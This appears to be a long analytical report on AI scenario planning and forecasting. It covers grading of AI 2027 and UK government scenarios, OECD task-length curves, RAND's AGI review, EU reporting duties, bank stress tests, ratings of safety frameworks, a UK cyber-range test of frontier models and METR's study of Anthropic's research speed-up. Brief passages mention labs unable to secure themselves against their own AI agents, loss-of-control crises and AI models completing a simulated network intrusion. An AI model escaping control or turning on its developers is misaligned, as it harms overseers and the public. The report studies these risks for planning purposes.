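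The group reported several failures. Its largest error was predicting that the public would care more about AI, as the survey it had chosen to measure this showed no increase. The mid-2026 chapter, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects and puts enormous effort into acquiring compute, also looks wrong. The group thought Anthropic and OpenAI had fallen short of the level of security it had predicted, because neither could yet protect itself against its own AI agents. Its prediction that the best Chinese models would trail the American ones by about six months was roughly right, as the measured gap was four months.

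On 10 November the AI Futures Project changed its view again, in an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction but put the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In nine months, the people who know the scenario best had gone from expecting its central event a year or more late to expecting it roughly on time, a date that the pace measured over nine months of 2025 could not determine precisely.

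### What the British government changed

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) replaced its old scenarios and published a list of the changes, but it did not grade the old set. It wrote that set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), quickly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. The old set became public only in April 2025, and the new one followed in June 2026.

| 2023 scenario | Closest 2026 scenario | Main changes in score |
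|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption from 2 to 1 |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1, global cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Augmented Growth (new) | Old story merged into Take-Off |

The office now expects stronger AI in Open Frontier, even though the scenario's capability score is lower. The scale has changed, so that even a 1 now stands for AI well beyond that of 2026.

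Some of the old assumptions are now out of date. In AI Disappoints, capabilities had improved only somewhat since the early 2020s and investors were looking for the next big thing. By 2026, spending by the largest technology companies had more than doubled in two years, and the office no longer thought it likely that AI would conclusively disappoint. AI Disrupts the Workforce relied on capable but narrow systems, whereas its successor has general ones that can do most of what a remote worker does. The 2023 report said that leading models had limited planning and reasoning abilities. The 2026 report describes agents that carry out long tasks with little help, and it says that the Chinese company DeepSeek ended America's uncontested lead in January 2025.

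The office's account of extreme risk changed too. In the earlier report, many experts considered existential risk very unlikely. A key finding in 2026 is that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" if governments do nothing.

Other changes corrected mistakes in the original reasoning. The office raised adoption in the workforce scenario from 3 to 5 because widespread job losses require many firms to use AI, which was already true in 2023. It also separated job losses from adoption after reviewers objected to combining them. It added Augmented Growth for balance, having deliberately left out any largely favourable future the first time.

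The list of critical uncertainties barely changed. The office reviewed the original five and decided that they still covered the main questions. It had been much less successful at guessing their levels, and it had warned in 2023 that parts of the scenarios might soon become dated. When the set came out in April 2025, its answers to those questions were already about a year and a half old.

### The OECD's curves against a 2026 measurement

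The Government Office for Science reports that by February 2026, AI could succeed half the time on software tasks that take people 12 hours, as measured by METR. This progress had already exceeded the OECD's "stalls" scenario, and it can also be used to test the faster scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues.

In the "continues" scenario, task length doubles every seven months and reaches 24 days in 2030. If those are 24-hour days, task length passes 12 hours about 39 months earlier, in October 2026 at the earliest. That is at least eight months after METR's measurement. If a day means eight hours of work, task length passes 12 hours even later.

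Even the "accelerates" curve was too slow over this stretch. The figures imply that it starts at about an hour and a half, so it needs three doublings to reach 12 hours. Under the OECD's rule, these take 7, 6.3 and 5.7 months, or 19 months in total. If the curve runs for five years to 2030, it starts in 2025 at the earliest and reaches 12 hours in August 2026 or later.

The office probably gives the wrong year for the start of the trend. It says that task length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024, but METR's 4-minute figure is for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours takes about seven and a half doublings. That is one doubling every 4.7 months over the 35 months since GPT-4's release, or one every three months using the office's date. Both rates are faster than the doubling every seven months that Hobbs and colleagues assumed.

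This doesn't refute the OECD's scenarios for 2030. The accelerating curve rises so steeply in its later years that it could easily overtake the real trend, and progress could still slow. The data cover only software tasks, at a success rate few employers would accept, and don't directly measure the other abilities the OECD rated, such as creativity or handling objects. But a company that took "continues" as its central case in early 2026 was planning for coding agents less capable than those already available.

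### Have scenarios improved any decisions?

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the British government used the 2023 set to stress-test policies, and that the set is in regular demand. The OECD says its paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. These statements show that people used the scenarios, but neither statement includes an example of a policy that turned out better as a result.

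Research on scenario planning in business has the same difficulty. Much of it is case histories, often written by the planners themselves, and surveys of whether participants found a workshop helpful. Comparing companies that use scenarios with those that don't is little better, since firms with time for such exercises may be richer or better run to begin with.

Experiments avoid that problem, but they measure narrower effects. In studies published in 1993, Paul Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through scenarios, which is an improvement because people's ranges are usually too narrow. In 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported that scenario planning made management students less influenced by how a problem was worded. Both results concern judgement in a classroom, so they could not establish whether a company that planned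 this way would make better investments.

A government could find out more at modest cost. GO-Science, which already offers departments help with its scenarios, could ask policy teams to write down their plans, then give the scenarios to a random half of the teams. Officials who don't know which teams received the scenarios could judge the revised plans. Some years later, GO-Science could count how many plans in each half had needed emergency changes.

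### RAND's review of AGI forecasting

In April 2026 RAND published a review of how researchers predict the arrival of AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, conclude that decision-makers rely on methods still in their infancy. Four things are missing:

- enough forecasts whose outcomes are already known, so that researchers can check how well forecasters' probabilities match events
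- benchmarks that models cannot quickly max out or game
- a continuous view of what the newest models can do
- independent tests of the influential models of AI progress

Benchmarks are a severe problem because the leading ones often become useless within two years. The worst miss in the grading of *AI 2027* was on SWE-bench Verified. The best score on that benchmark had reached 81% by the end of 2025, so it was running out of room to measure progress when the graders needed it.

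Forecasts also depend on definitions. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The researchers don't think definitions explain all the variation, since people with similar training who look at the same data still disagree widely.

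Sarma and colleagues advise using forecasts to structure scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They choose contingencies that are plausible, serious and hard to cope with, especially those nobody is ready for. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat short AI timelines the same way, and to ask forecasters conditional questions, such as how the outlook would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy. An official who hears only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether her choice would alter it.

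They also recommend triggers that would force planners to reconsider, such as AI systems completing software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Two months later, the Government Office for Science mentioned early signs that task lengths might rise to weeks, so officials who adopted the first trigger should already be watching it closely.

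The review synthesises existing work and doesn't test whether planning this way leads to better decisions. Its summary says, as a matter of experience, that preparing for harder futures often produces tools that are useful in easier ones. The review also argues that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. RAND discloses that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but it is in tension with the recommendation that forecasters be independent.

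### Why a detailed story convinces

Adding an event to a story can never make the story more probable, because every future in which the longer story happens is also one in which the shorter story happens. People often judge the longer story more likely anyway, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration that added detail can make a claim seem more probable. They described Linda to students as an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice in college, then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

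Another of their experiments comes closer to scenario planning. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, they asked one group of professional analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The average answers were 0.14% and 0.47%, so the more specific story seemed over three times as likely, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break. Each group saw only one version, so the result can't be explained the way some critics explain the Linda problem, by saying that people who see both descriptions take "bank teller" to mean a teller who isn't a feminist.

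The arithmetic for an AI story looks like this, with invented probabilities.

| Event added to the story | Chance, given the events before it | Chance of the whole story so far |
|---|---|---|
| An American company automates most of its coding by the end of 2027 | 60% | 60% |
| A Chinese rival steals the company's best model | 50% | 30% |
| The US government gives the company its competitors' compute | 40% | 12% |

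A scenario can read smoothly because each step gives a reason for the next, yet still be unlikely. If it has three steps, each with about a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has only about a one in eight chance of happening. Small details lower the odds too. A scenario with 20 independent details, each 95% likely, has a 36% chance of getting them all right.

By the same arithmetic, nobody should have expected all of *AI 2027* to happen, so the AI Futures Project was right to grade its predictions one at a time. Even Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, thought 2030 was the most reasonable date for AI that outperforms the best human coders, whereas the scenario has it in March 2027.

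### When a scenario isn't a prediction

Scenario planners reply that they aren't making predictions. That is a good reply when an official asks how a law would work in Take-Off, because she doesn't need to know how likely Take-Off is. It is less useful when she has money to prepare for only two of the five futures, because the most vivid story may then get the money. The AI Futures Project also has less claim to this reply, because it uses its scenario as a method of forecasting.

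Schoemaker thought that scenarios work partly by exploiting the conjunction fallacy. A detailed story makes people take seriously a future they would otherwise dismiss, which offsets their overconfidence. If he is right, detail helps planners consider a neglected future but harms their judgment of how much weight to give it. They can guard against this by estimating the probability of a short, checkable statement before anyone reads the story, and by cutting details the decision doesn't need. Slow Burn includes young people who depend on AI companions and populist parties that campaign against AI. A health ministry may need to consider both, but the scenario's 2028 market correction matters far more to someone ordering a data centre.

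A scenario can be flawed even if nobody offers it as a prediction. It may be inconsistent, as the 2023 workforce story was when it combined widespread job losses with middling adoption. It may also start from an outdated picture of the present, like the OECD's "stalls" scenario, with its four-hour tasks in 2030. A whole set can also be too one-sided to test a plan. Sarma and colleagues warn against comfortable futures, but the 2023 British set had no favourable future at all, so an official could not use it to judge the downsides of a strict rule if AI turned out well.

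Most scenario sets also don't state what would make them obsolete. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) shows one way to fix this, by stating in advance what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts. It grades eight claims from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027, and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong claim was that open-source models would fade, which weakens the essay's argument about competition between countries. If Hobbs and colleagues had said what evidence would rule out "stalls", such as any measured task length above four hours, readers would have known in the month of publication to drop that row.

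## How do organisations share scenarios and results?

A company that tests its compute order against someone else's scenario needs to know the exact assumptions behind it. Otherwise, if two companies get different results from the same scenario, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from their plans or from how they interpreted the scenario.

### What a reusable scenario has to state

Someone reusing a scenario needs seven pieces of information: when it starts, how far ahead it runs, which assumptions stay fixed, which quantities vary and in what units, which actions the writers left out, how to measure the outcome, and which version it is. The table below shows which of these are included in Slow Burn, the British Government Office for Science scenario in which AI progress slows after 2028.

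| Item | What Slow Burn states | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2026, which readers have to infer | a cutoff date for the evidence |
| Horizon | 2030, with a short outlook to 2040 | a year-by-year path |
| Fixed assumptions | AI spreads about as slowly as electricity did in the early 20th century | how much compute exists and what it costs |
| Variables and units | six scores from 1 to 5 | units, such as the percentage fall in the 2028 market correction |
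| Excluded actions | any response by the British government | whether users may also change what AI developers do |
| Outcome measures | none, as departments bring their own objectives | a measure that two departments could both use |
| Version | June 2026, with a list of changes since the previous set | one consistent score for access to models |

The score for access to models is 3 in the narrative and the chart but 2 in the list of changes, so 3 is probably right. A team that copied the 2 would test its plan against a future with tighter access than the narrative describes.

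CFG fills more of these gaps. It gives a cutoff date of April 2025, describes each scenario year by year, and measures the largest training run by the number of calculations it uses. That number starts at 4.6 × 10²⁶ for 2024, an estimate for xAI's Grok 3. CFG states how fast the number grows in each scenario and how quickly that growth slows, so another team can check the projection or replace it.

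CFG's method would still cause trouble because it defines one factor, a narrow American lead, in two ways. The list of factors defines it as a lead of less than one year over China, but the rule for discarding inconsistent futures defines it as a lead of at least one year. That rule removes futures in which the factor is true, one developer is far ahead of everyone else, and no treaty exists. Two teams could therefore both follow CFG's method and discard different futures. A team using the first definition would discard those in which the clear leader is not American, while a team using the second would discard those in which an American company dominates.

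### How sharing works today

The British set comes closest to a common baseline. The Government Office for Science published it under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt it if they credit the source. Thirteen departments and other government bodies contributed to the workshops. The office wants departments to plan from the same assumptions about AI and encourages each to write a version for its own field.

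The Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of the five scenarios (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off), treating very capable AI as given. It also redefined the uncertainties. Access now meant whether the health system has the infrastructure to use AI at scale, and global cooperation largely meant whether Britain builds its own AI or buys it. The department then refined the scenarios through interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry.

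These changes suit a health ministry, but they make its results harder to combine with anyone else's. A finding that a plan fails when global cooperation is low now means something different in the ministry than in the Home Office. Dropping Slow Burn and Open Frontier also removed the two futures in which AI remains poor at open-ended work, so the ministry would never test a hospital plan that relies on very capable AI against a future without it. The Government Office for Science advises departments to ask where their plans fail in each scenario, but it sets no format for recording the answers.

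The International AI Safety Report 2026 used the OECD's scenarios as evidence. A report can use these four descriptions of AI progress, by Hobbs and colleagues, without testing any plan against them, so this kind of sharing doesn't provide results on how plans perform in each scenario.

Researchers also exchange drafts in person. Convergence Analysis founded the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group in which researchers from civil society organisations met regularly to share ideas and criticise each other's scenarios. CFG took part while writing its own scenarios.

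Many of the same people have worked on several sets of scenarios. Hamish Hobbs, who co-wrote the OECD paper, contributed to both the British set and CFG's. Anton Korinek, who co-wrote Anthropic's economic scenarios, advised on the British set, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* advised CFG. This overlap spreads good ideas quickly and probably catches errors. It also makes agreement between the sets weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams.

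Some organisers publish their method along with the results. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes an exercise in which participants wrote a story in five stages, from the present to artificial superintelligence, and then discussed it in groups of three. The organisers published instructions, a template for a simplified version, and the scenarios of six participants who agreed to share them. Nearly all of the 23 survey respondents thought the exercise was a good use of their time, and most found the writing more valuable than the discussion.

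The organisers had group members ask each other when they would expect superintelligence if they saw one person's story come true up to a given stage. Two people can answer this about the same story, so they can find out whether they disagree about what will happen or about what those events would mean. A reader who reran the workshop for another group dropped such questions and instead asked everyone to forecast the same seven benchmark scores. That made the answers directly comparable, though the reader later thought three benchmarks would have been enough for the time available.

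### Two attempts at a common format

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Carnegie Mellon University have tried to standardise the scenarios that organisations use to test AI systems. These scenarios describe people using AI at work rather than possible futures, but the problem of comparing results is the same. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) started with 17 experts from the American financial sector, some from its largest institutions, who described six uses of AI, such as drafting credit memos and filing reports of suspicious transactions.

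Each description had to fill in a worksheet with six elements: the use, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the expected good and bad effects, and the measures of performance. To turn a use into a testable scenario, the researchers added a title, a one-sentence description, a story of somebody using the system, and an objective for the evaluator. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the scenarios in three steps:

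1. It wrote titles and descriptions.
2. It added users, outcomes, benefits, risks and measures.
3. It wrote the stories and the evaluators' objectives.

Two researchers checked every scenario after each step and adjusted the prompts when the output was inconsistent. They checked the titles first so they could drop unrealistic ideas before the model wrote full stories based on them. The process produced 107 scenarios, which the team sent to other experts in the sector for review.

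The method gives other teams something specific to copy, but the researchers haven't shown that it makes evaluations more comparable. They say it is an open question how similar two scenarios must be for a fair comparison. They also haven't tested their checklist for judging whether a scenario is ready to use. In the published checklist, the questions about the evaluator's objective repeat those about the title and description, so a team that followed it would never check whether the objective was any good. All the uses the experts offered were internal to their companies, which leaves out cases where a mistake reaches a customer directly.

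In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked what a government would need to be able to do in each of several possible crises. They chose four kinds of threat and varied each along three predefined yes-or-no axes.

| Threat | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | few or many hold the capability | harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or has not begun improving itself |
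| Concentration of power | somebody intends the outcome or nobody does | the actor is or is not authorised | AI acts alone or a person approves |
| Biological threats | somebody intends the outcome or nobody does | the actor is or is not authorised | few or many hold the capability |
| Cyberattacks | somebody intends the outcome or nobody does | few or many hold the capability | AI acts alone or a person approves |

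Stating the axes along which scenarios vary lets critics see what the set leaves out. The American government's National Planning Scenarios lacked this check. Twelve of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities the country thought it needed.

For each crisis, the researchers ask whether a capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then rate its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3 and record their assumptions so that others can challenge the ratings. A government can apply several decision rules to the same ratings, such as choosing capabilities that help in many crises without doing much harm.

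The team had rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so it treats the results as illustrative. The ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except one, which counted only measures able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off access to a deployed AI system qualified in 32%. Responding to loss of control required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them.

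Mengesha and colleagues also linked their scenarios to the British set by judging whether each crisis could happen in each of the five British futures. They found that every crisis could happen in at least two of the futures, but most could not happen in Slow Burn. Other teams could use this method to connect scenario sets written by different people with little effort. However, the judgements are the researchers' own, and they call them a first pass.

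The library should contain 32 scenarios, eight combinations for each of four threats, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another. Where several scenarios fitted one combination, the team chose the most severe, which biases the set towards crises that demand more from governments. The researchers acknowledge that when every scenario counts equally, the mix of scenarios in the library implicitly weights the results. In the earlier example, counting misuse twice changed the best release plan for the same reason.

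### What climate researchers share

Climate researchers have a much more developed system. They start from five shared scenarios, called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. Each pathway combines a story about how the world develops with figures for population, education, urbanisation and economic growth. For example, world population in 2100 is about 7 billion in the pathway built around sustainability and more than 12 billion in the one built around rivalry between regions. CFG drew on these pathways when it designed its AI scenarios.

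The pathways leave out new climate policy. Researchers add it separately by choosing a limit on warming and asking what it would take to meet that limit in each future. This separates the scenario from the strategy, and it can show that a goal is unachievable in some futures. In the regional rivalry pathway, no modelling team found a way to meet the target that roughly corresponds to keeping warming below 2°C.

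In climate research, several teams run the same pathways through different models of energy, land use and the economy. They report results in a common template, with columns for the model, scenario, region, variable, unit and year. A row might give carbon dioxide emissions in millions of tonnes a year. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria runs public databases of these results, and the UN climate panel's 2022 report on cutting emissions drew on more than a thousand vetted scenarios from one of them. Climate scientists also select a few common emissions paths and run them through their own models of the atmosphere and oceans, so differences in warming between models under the same path can't be caused by the emissions.

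AI scenarios don't fit together in this way. The table below puts a middle scenario from each of four sets into a simplified version of the climate template.

| Source | Scenario | Region | Variable | Unit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | Substantial | US | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | % | +8.3 |
| Karger and colleagues | Moderate | US | GDP growth, 2025–2029 | % a year | 2.6 |
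| Hobbs and colleagues | Progress continues | not specified | longest software task AI finishes half the time, 2030 | days | 24 |
| Government Office for Science | Augmented Growth | UK | labour displacement, 2030 | score from 1 to 5 | 2 |

No two rows share a variable. The first two come closest because both concern American GDP, but converting one into the other takes extra assumptions. If the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, the 8.3% gain in the substantial scenario implies growth of about 3.6% a year if it builds up over five years, or about 4% if it builds up over four. Both figures are above the 3.3% that Karger and colleagues' economists gave for rapid progress, and well above the 2.6% they gave for moderate progress.

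The two studies also describe different futures, so the gap might come from how capable AI becomes in each or from how each models the economic effects of equally capable AI. A climate researcher could separate these causes by running one future through both models. Nobody can do that for AI yet, because the field has no agreed futures, common list of variables or public database of results.

AI researchers already have some units that could go into a template, including the number of calculations in a training run, the length of tasks that AI can complete, and GDP, but they lack an organisation to maintain the rest. Convergence Analysis, which founded the AI Scenarios Network, had a team of ten when it launched as an institute, according to *Announcing Convergence Analysis*. A database requires staff to check submissions for years, and modelling teams need money to model scenarios that they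 didn't choose.

Shared scenarios can also spread a mistake across many studies. For years, many climate studies treated the pathway with the highest emissions as business as usual, even after it had come to look unlikely. The editors of an AI scenario database would need to review or retire each scenario on a set schedule, probably every year, given how quickly the sets from 2023 and 2025 went out of date.

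### What the EU asks developers to report

The European Union has come closest to making AI developers write scenarios for an outside body. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks (large-scale harms), report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the EU's code of practice turns these duties into specific steps that go far beyond current industry practice. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers may show that they comply with the Act in other ways. The European Commission could begin enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

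Under the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a developer identifies the systemic risks of its model and writes scenarios for each. For example, it might describe how a criminal with little training could use the model to shut down a hospital's network. The developer also sets criteria for which risks are acceptable. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, explains that signatories review their risk framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if there are doubts about it. The code's suggested safety measures include staged access.

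Before placing a model on the market, a signatory sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report covers how the developer identified and analysed the risks. EU law requires officials to protect trade secrets they receive. Developers need to publish only a summary of the report, and only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive details from the summary.

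The AI Office can compare several developers' scenarios, which no outside researcher can do. The comparison will be difficult because each developer writes its own scenarios. One may describe a skilled attacker and another a novice, so a lower estimate of risk may only reflect a weaker attacker. The office could reduce this problem by asking every developer to include the same two or three scenarios alongside its own.

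The duties also leave out much of what a scaling strategy depends on. The scenarios concern harm from a model, so a developer doesn't have to show how it would cope with a chip shortage or a fall in revenue. The Model Report is due at market release, but one of OpenAI's incidents in September 2026 involved a model still in training.

### How much to publish

Outsiders need to read a scenario to check or reuse it, but companies have good reasons to keep their results private. Choong and colleagues propose sharing the evaluation method and the scenarios while protecting sensitive data and results. This works well for the scenarios themselves, since a company can publish a story about a chip shortage without revealing anything about its orders.

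Results are harder to publish safely because they can reveal a company's plans. In the compute table at the start, a company loses money whenever demand is smaller than its order. If it publishes only that it would make a loss when demand is $250 billion and a profit when demand is $400 billion, rivals can work out that it ordered between $250 billion and $400 billion of compute. Results for more scenarios would narrow that range, and if the company adds that the loss is $50 billion, rivals know the order is exactly $300 billion. Competitors that exchanged such plans directly might also break competition law. An outside body could avoid most of these problems by collecting the plans, running the scenarios and publishing only combined results. Supervisors already have access to confidential data when they run bank stress tests.

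Some organisations share within a closed group instead. ORX is an association for managing operational risk in the financial industry. Its *Scenarios Working Group February Discussions* describes meetings where subscribers discussed their AI risk scenarios, but only subscribers can read the full account. Members may speak more freely this way, but researchers and the public can't check whether the group has overlooked something.

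Secrecy also affects published scenarios. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* states that nobody used proprietary information, although some participants worked in the industry. CFG left people with direct industry ties out of its expert group to keep it independent. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean the scenarios come from people who either don't know what developers have built internally or can't mention it. The British office took advice from staff at Google DeepMind and IBM, which may have given it better information but made it less independent.

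Misuse scenarios call for a different line between public and private information. Mengesha and colleagues drew every scenario in their library from published sources and described government functions, not methods of attack. They argue that allied governments can exchange the library without classification problems, because it describes threats and contains no intelligence. They also think an adversary could work out the gaps without their help.

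That defence holds for the library, which assumes a generic, competent government, but it would not hold for the recommended next step, an audit of what each country can actually do. An attacker would learn far more from reading that a particular country can't shut down a rogue model quickly than from reading that governments need to be able to. Governments could publish the scenarios and the list of capabilities needed to handle them, and share the audits only with allies and the agencies that have to close the gaps.

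## Can scenarios be used to compare AI developers?

An investor, a large customer or a regulator may want to know which of two AI developers would cope better with a chip shortage, a fall in sales or a six-month ban on new releases. Each developer could answer for itself, but the answers are comparable only if four conditions hold.

- Both companies face the same scenario, with the same numbers. Otherwise one may read "a severe chip shortage" as losing a tenth of its order and the other as losing nine-tenths.
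- The evaluator judges both by the same outcome measure, such as the cash left after a year.
- The evaluator runs both companies through one model. If each uses its own, a gap between their results may come from the models.
- Somebody outside the companies checks their private data, including how much compute each has ordered and which contracts it can cancel.

Bank supervisors come closest to meeting all four, so their stress tests are a good standard for judging what people have tried with AI.

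### How a supervisor tests banks

Each year, the US Federal Reserve tests how the country's largest banks would fare in a hypothetical recession, using the same scenario for every bank. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by a third and commercial property prices fell by 30%. The 22 banks gave the Fed detailed data on their loans and investments, and the Fed used its own models to project each bank's losses and income over nine quarters. It assumed that every bank would stay the same size throughout.

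The main outcome measure is a capital ratio, which compares shareholders' money in a bank with the bank's assets, counting risky assets more heavily. The combined ratio for all 22 banks fell from 13.4% to a low of 11.6%, against a legal minimum of 4.5%. The size of each bank's own fall helps determine how much extra capital it must hold, so a worse result costs the bank money.

Even this test uses slightly different scenarios for different banks. Those with large trading businesses are also tested against a sudden shock to financial markets, so their results differ from an ordinary lender's partly because the scenarios differ.

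Banks also run the recession through their own models. In 2023, Bank of America and Citigroup announced that their results differed from the Fed's and asked the Fed to explain the gap. Both sides had started from the same recession and the same banks, so the difference came largely from the models. If the Fed ranked banks by the banks' own results, a bank could move up by using a more optimistic model.

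Results also depend on judgements about the data. Goldman Sachs challenged its result in 2024, and the Fed lowered Goldman's extra capital requirement from 6.4% to 6.2% after agreeing that some expenses in the bank's reports were one-off.

The Fed ran a looser exercise on climate risk in 2023 with six banks: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. Using their own models, the banks estimated what would happen to their loans after a severe hurricane in the Northeast, after a second disaster that each bank chose, and during a ten-year shift to cleaner energy. Many lacked basic facts, such as how well borrowers had insured their buildings, and bought estimates from outside suppliers.

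In its 2024 summary, the Fed reported that the banks' approaches had varied with their businesses, data and views of the risk. A bank that expected higher losses from the hurricane than another might have lent more to owners of vulnerable buildings or used a more pessimistic model. The Fed published only combined results and did not rank the banks. The pilot still helped the banks find out what they didn't know about their own borrowers. The EU's reporting duties for AI developers resemble this pilot more than the annual test, because each developer writes its own scenarios and does its own analysis.

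### Rating twelve safety documents

No supervisor tests AI developers this way. The most detailed public ranking compares their safety frameworks, the policies companies publish on handling catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The team did the scoring for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations from the framework, a reason and a suggested improvement, so a company or a critic can dispute any of them.

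Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The study also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
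| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The overall ceiling matches the simple average of the four parts, so they are probably weighted equally. If governance counted for half and the other parts shared the rest equally, the ceiling would rise to 61% even if no company changed what it had written. Companies with well-documented governance would also move up the ranking.

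The companies share several weaknesses. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because they use words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail something like an executive in charge of risk.

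This ranking meets two of the four conditions, because one team applied one set of criteria to every company. But it uses no scenario and no private data. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what they have written, and that they scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. They also found that most companies say they "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing development, which makes their decisions hard to predict. An investor can't tell from a score of 34% how long a company would keep paying its safety staff if sales halved, or whether it would delay a release while a rival was catching up.

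Ratings of documents also become outdated quickly. Anthropic revised its policy and dropped its promise to pause about two months after this rating appeared. Several companies, including Anthropic under its new policy, measure risk partly against what their competitors are doing. To test such a company in a scenario, an evaluator would first have to specify how its competitors behave, which a bank supervisor doesn't need to do for each bank.

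Lawmakers have started to give developers' frameworks legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law gives companies a reason to promise less, since they then have less to violate. A public ranking that rewards firm commitments creates the opposite incentive.

### Two models on one simulated network

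Evaluators can give models from different companies the same test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to steal protected data. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten.

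This comparison is much cleaner than the framework scores because the scenario, measure and evaluator were the same for both models. But one model succeeded three times and the other twice in 20 total attempts, which is too small a difference to rank them. The network also had no active defenders, so the results don't show how either model would do against a company that was watching for an attack.

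The results are even weaker evidence of which company is safer or better prepared. The two models have nearly equal abilities, but Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to its ordinary customers with safeguards against hacking requests. The test doesn't measure whether either company could stop thieves from copying its model, or what it would do if customers misused it. It is also unclear whether a high score is good, since the same ability that helps a customer find flaws in her own network could help the criminals a regulator worries about.

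### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026 METR came closest to meeting the condition about checked private data. Anthropic let four METR researchers study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, records of spending on running AI agents, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld data in a few cases.

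METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR's best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

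Several other estimates of Anthropic's acceleration appeared within a few months. The ones below come from thezvi and Infobae, as well as Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

| Estimate | Who made it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| "not yet" 2 | Anthropic, in its public risk report of August | speed-up of research |
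| 1.97 | METR, using the private version of that report | speed-up implied by one leading indicator |
| at least 1.5 | Anthropic, in the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 | speed-up of progress |
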